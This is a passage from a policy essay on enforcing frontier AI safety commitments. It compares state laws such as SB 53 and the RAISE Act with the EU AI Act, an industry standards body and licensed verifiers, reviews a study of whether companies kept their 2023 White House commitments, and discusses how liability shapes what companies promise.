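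This turns a promise into a legal duty without requiring the state to understand the engineering, but the state then has to work with whatever the company wrote. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without protections that its own framework required for models with "High" cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those protections only for models that could also work independently for long periods. A developer that writes its own framework can always claim to know best what the text meant. A court might interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

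SB 53 also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement is better than allowing silent changes, but much weaker than the waiting period a fair revision rule would impose.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state set that objective itself, regardless of what a company had published, although "unreasonable" would have been hard to check. The final law dropped the ban and follows California's approach more closely. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

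Illinois requires safety audits, which go beyond the transparency plans and incident reports in other states' laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework, but needs an outside standard to judge whether that framework is adequate. Crowell & Moring also report that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which combines internal risk management with independent evaluation, so the state requirements may not be final.

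#### The state

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whatever their own policies say. The 2025 Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Signatories must write a safety framework that includes criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, and give it to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that it complies with the law.

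Even in Europe, the developer drafts the acceptance criterion, but the Commission can reject it as inadequate. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The state has the best claim to decide how much danger the public should bear. But, as with other goal-based rules, it needs expert staff who can challenge what a company proposes. Companies outside Europe may also release a model elsewhere first.

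#### An industry standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write common standards themselves. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) reported in September that they were considering a body that would regulate its own members. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had at first wanted federal oversight and were modelling the body on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), they hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

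The missing oversight makes the comparison with FINRA misleading. FINRA is private, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules and hears appeals from its decisions. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join FINRA, so it can't escape a penalty by resigning, whereas an AI company could leave a voluntary body if it disliked a ruling.

The members of an industry body know which tests are informative and could update a standard in weeks. A common standard would also let outsiders compare companies, which is impossible while each company writes its own definitions. But the three companies would have reason to choose tests that they already pass and that smaller rivals find expensive. Crowell & Moring also warns that the accord's promise to meet and set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged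 coordination to "pace" AI development. A government agency that approved the rules could help with both problems.

#### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a system of public and private regulation in "Regulatory Markets" (2023). The government sets the required results, such as a maximum rate of a given harm, and licenses private regulators. Every AI company must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving the results. The government monitors their performance and withdraws the licence of any that fail.

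This separates a political decision about acceptable risk from a technical one about tests. It also gives somebody a stronger commercial reason to invent better tests than a government department or a developer's own auditor has.

Companies may shop for the most lenient verifier, much as a developer can repeat a test in private until it passes. The government could prevent this by making companies register each application and by publishing rejections. It would be harder to stop verifiers from becoming more lenient over time to keep their customers. New Zealand's private building certifiers had the same incentive, and so did the credit rating agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis.

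Competition among verifiers works only if the government can tell good ones from bad ones. It could compare the records of verifiers' clients on frequent harms, but for catastrophes it would have to examine the verifiers' methods. That takes much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to let the government do without.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over harm. That protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose a lenient certifier. Crowell & Moring reported in October 2026 that new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors. Validation can keep out unqualified auditors, but those who pass still need a standard to apply.

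### Whether companies kept earlier promises

The 2026 accord had a precedent. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including red-teaming, protecting model weights and reporting what their models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024.

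The commitments contained no test for whether a company had kept them, so the researchers wrote one. They divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple, which had signed a year later than most of the others, scored lowest at 13%.

| Commitment | Average score | Why the figure needs care |
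|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made sound and images | 92% | Many companies passed because they made no such models |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Half the companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Publishing more detail could help thieves |

The paper's main text gives an average score of 22.9% for model weights, but its summary gives 17%, which fits the individual scores in the paper. Eleven companies scored zero, and the highest score, reached by three companies, was two of the three indicators.

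A score of zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. A company with excellent security could score zero if it published nothing about it. Most of the commitments didn't require publication, so some companies may have kept a promise without getting credit. Others got credit too easily, such as Meta, which passed on child protection because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

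Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. If each had passed about 53% of the items, they would have agreed on about half by chance, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.5. They blamed much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state the specific goal and what evidence would be enough to show a company has met it, but the 2026 accord states neither.

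The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the next eight. But the first group included the leading developers, which had bigger safety teams and might have published as much without the commitments. Voluntary promises can lose force when the government that asked for them leaves office. After the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that only some of the 16 companies said they would keep theirs. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

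The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, has since graded companies against its own criteria. The highest overall grade in its summer 2025 index was Anthropic's C+. Such an index can give a low grade to a company that promises little and keeps every promise, even though that company would score well in a compliance study. But the companies never agreed to the criteria, so they can dismiss a bad grade as one group's opinion.

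### Whether accountability makes companies promise less

If a company is penalized only when it misses its published objective, its lawyers will advise it to publish an easy one. Suppose a developer expects its safeguards to let through 1 attempt in 4,000, but thinks a new jailbreak could raise that to 1 in 1,000. If it publishes the rate it expects, it risks a fine and bad publicity. If it publishes 1 in 500, it almost certainly avoids both. The safeguards are the same at first, but the public has a less accurate idea of how well they work. Later, when managers need to cut costs, the engineers can let the rate rise eightfold and still meet the objective.

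Some evidence suggests that this happens, though it is easy to overstate. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. But the company blamed competition, and it had already put its legal commitments under SB 53 in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI also has separate documents for its legal duties and its wider safety policy. A company can therefore keep an ambitious policy that nobody can enforce alongside a modest one that a state can enforce, and readers may mistake the ambitious policy for the binding one.

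Companies also use weak wording when they face no penalty. Those that signed the accord said only that they "will aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January, although nobody could fine them for missing the date. If companies hedge even then, removing penalties won't make their commitments precise.

#### Minimum standards

If the law sets a minimum standard, such as the limit of 1 bypass in 20 serious attempts, a company can't escape it by promising less. But the company may still promise only the minimum, as builders often build only to code. The standard must therefore be strict enough to be useful, and somebody has to raise it as safeguards improve.

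Lawmakers could weaken the incentive to set modest objectives by requiring companies to publish their results as well. If every developer had to report how its safeguards performed in the same independent test, a company that promised at most 1 failure in 500 and achieved 1 in 4,000 would look better than a rival that made the same promise and barely met it. Companies would start preparing for the test, so the overseer would have to keep replacing the questions.

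#### Liability that ignores the company's own text

Courts can hold a company responsible for carelessness regardless of what it promised. In the American case of *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost coal barges in a storm in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio to receive weather forecasts. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios then, so the tugs had met the industry standard. A federal appeals court held in 1932 that meeting this standard was no excuse, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

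An AI company gains little by publishing a weak objective if a court can compare its conduct with what a careful developer would have done. The company's published figures might even help the victim if they show that it knew how to do better. That gives the company's lawyers another reason to advise against publishing figures, so liability works best alongside a duty to publish certain results.

Liability has limits, especially for very large harms. It usually applies only after somebody has been harmed, and the victim has to prove that the model caused the harm. A company also can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year. If the company has $50 billion, it can expect to pay at most $50 million a year, so a purely selfish company would take into account only a tenth of the expected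 harm. A legal minimum standard applies before any accident and doesn't depend on how much the company can pay afterwards. Compulsory insurance could also help, because an insurer has its own reasons to inspect the safeguards, though no insurer is likely to cover the whole $500 billion.
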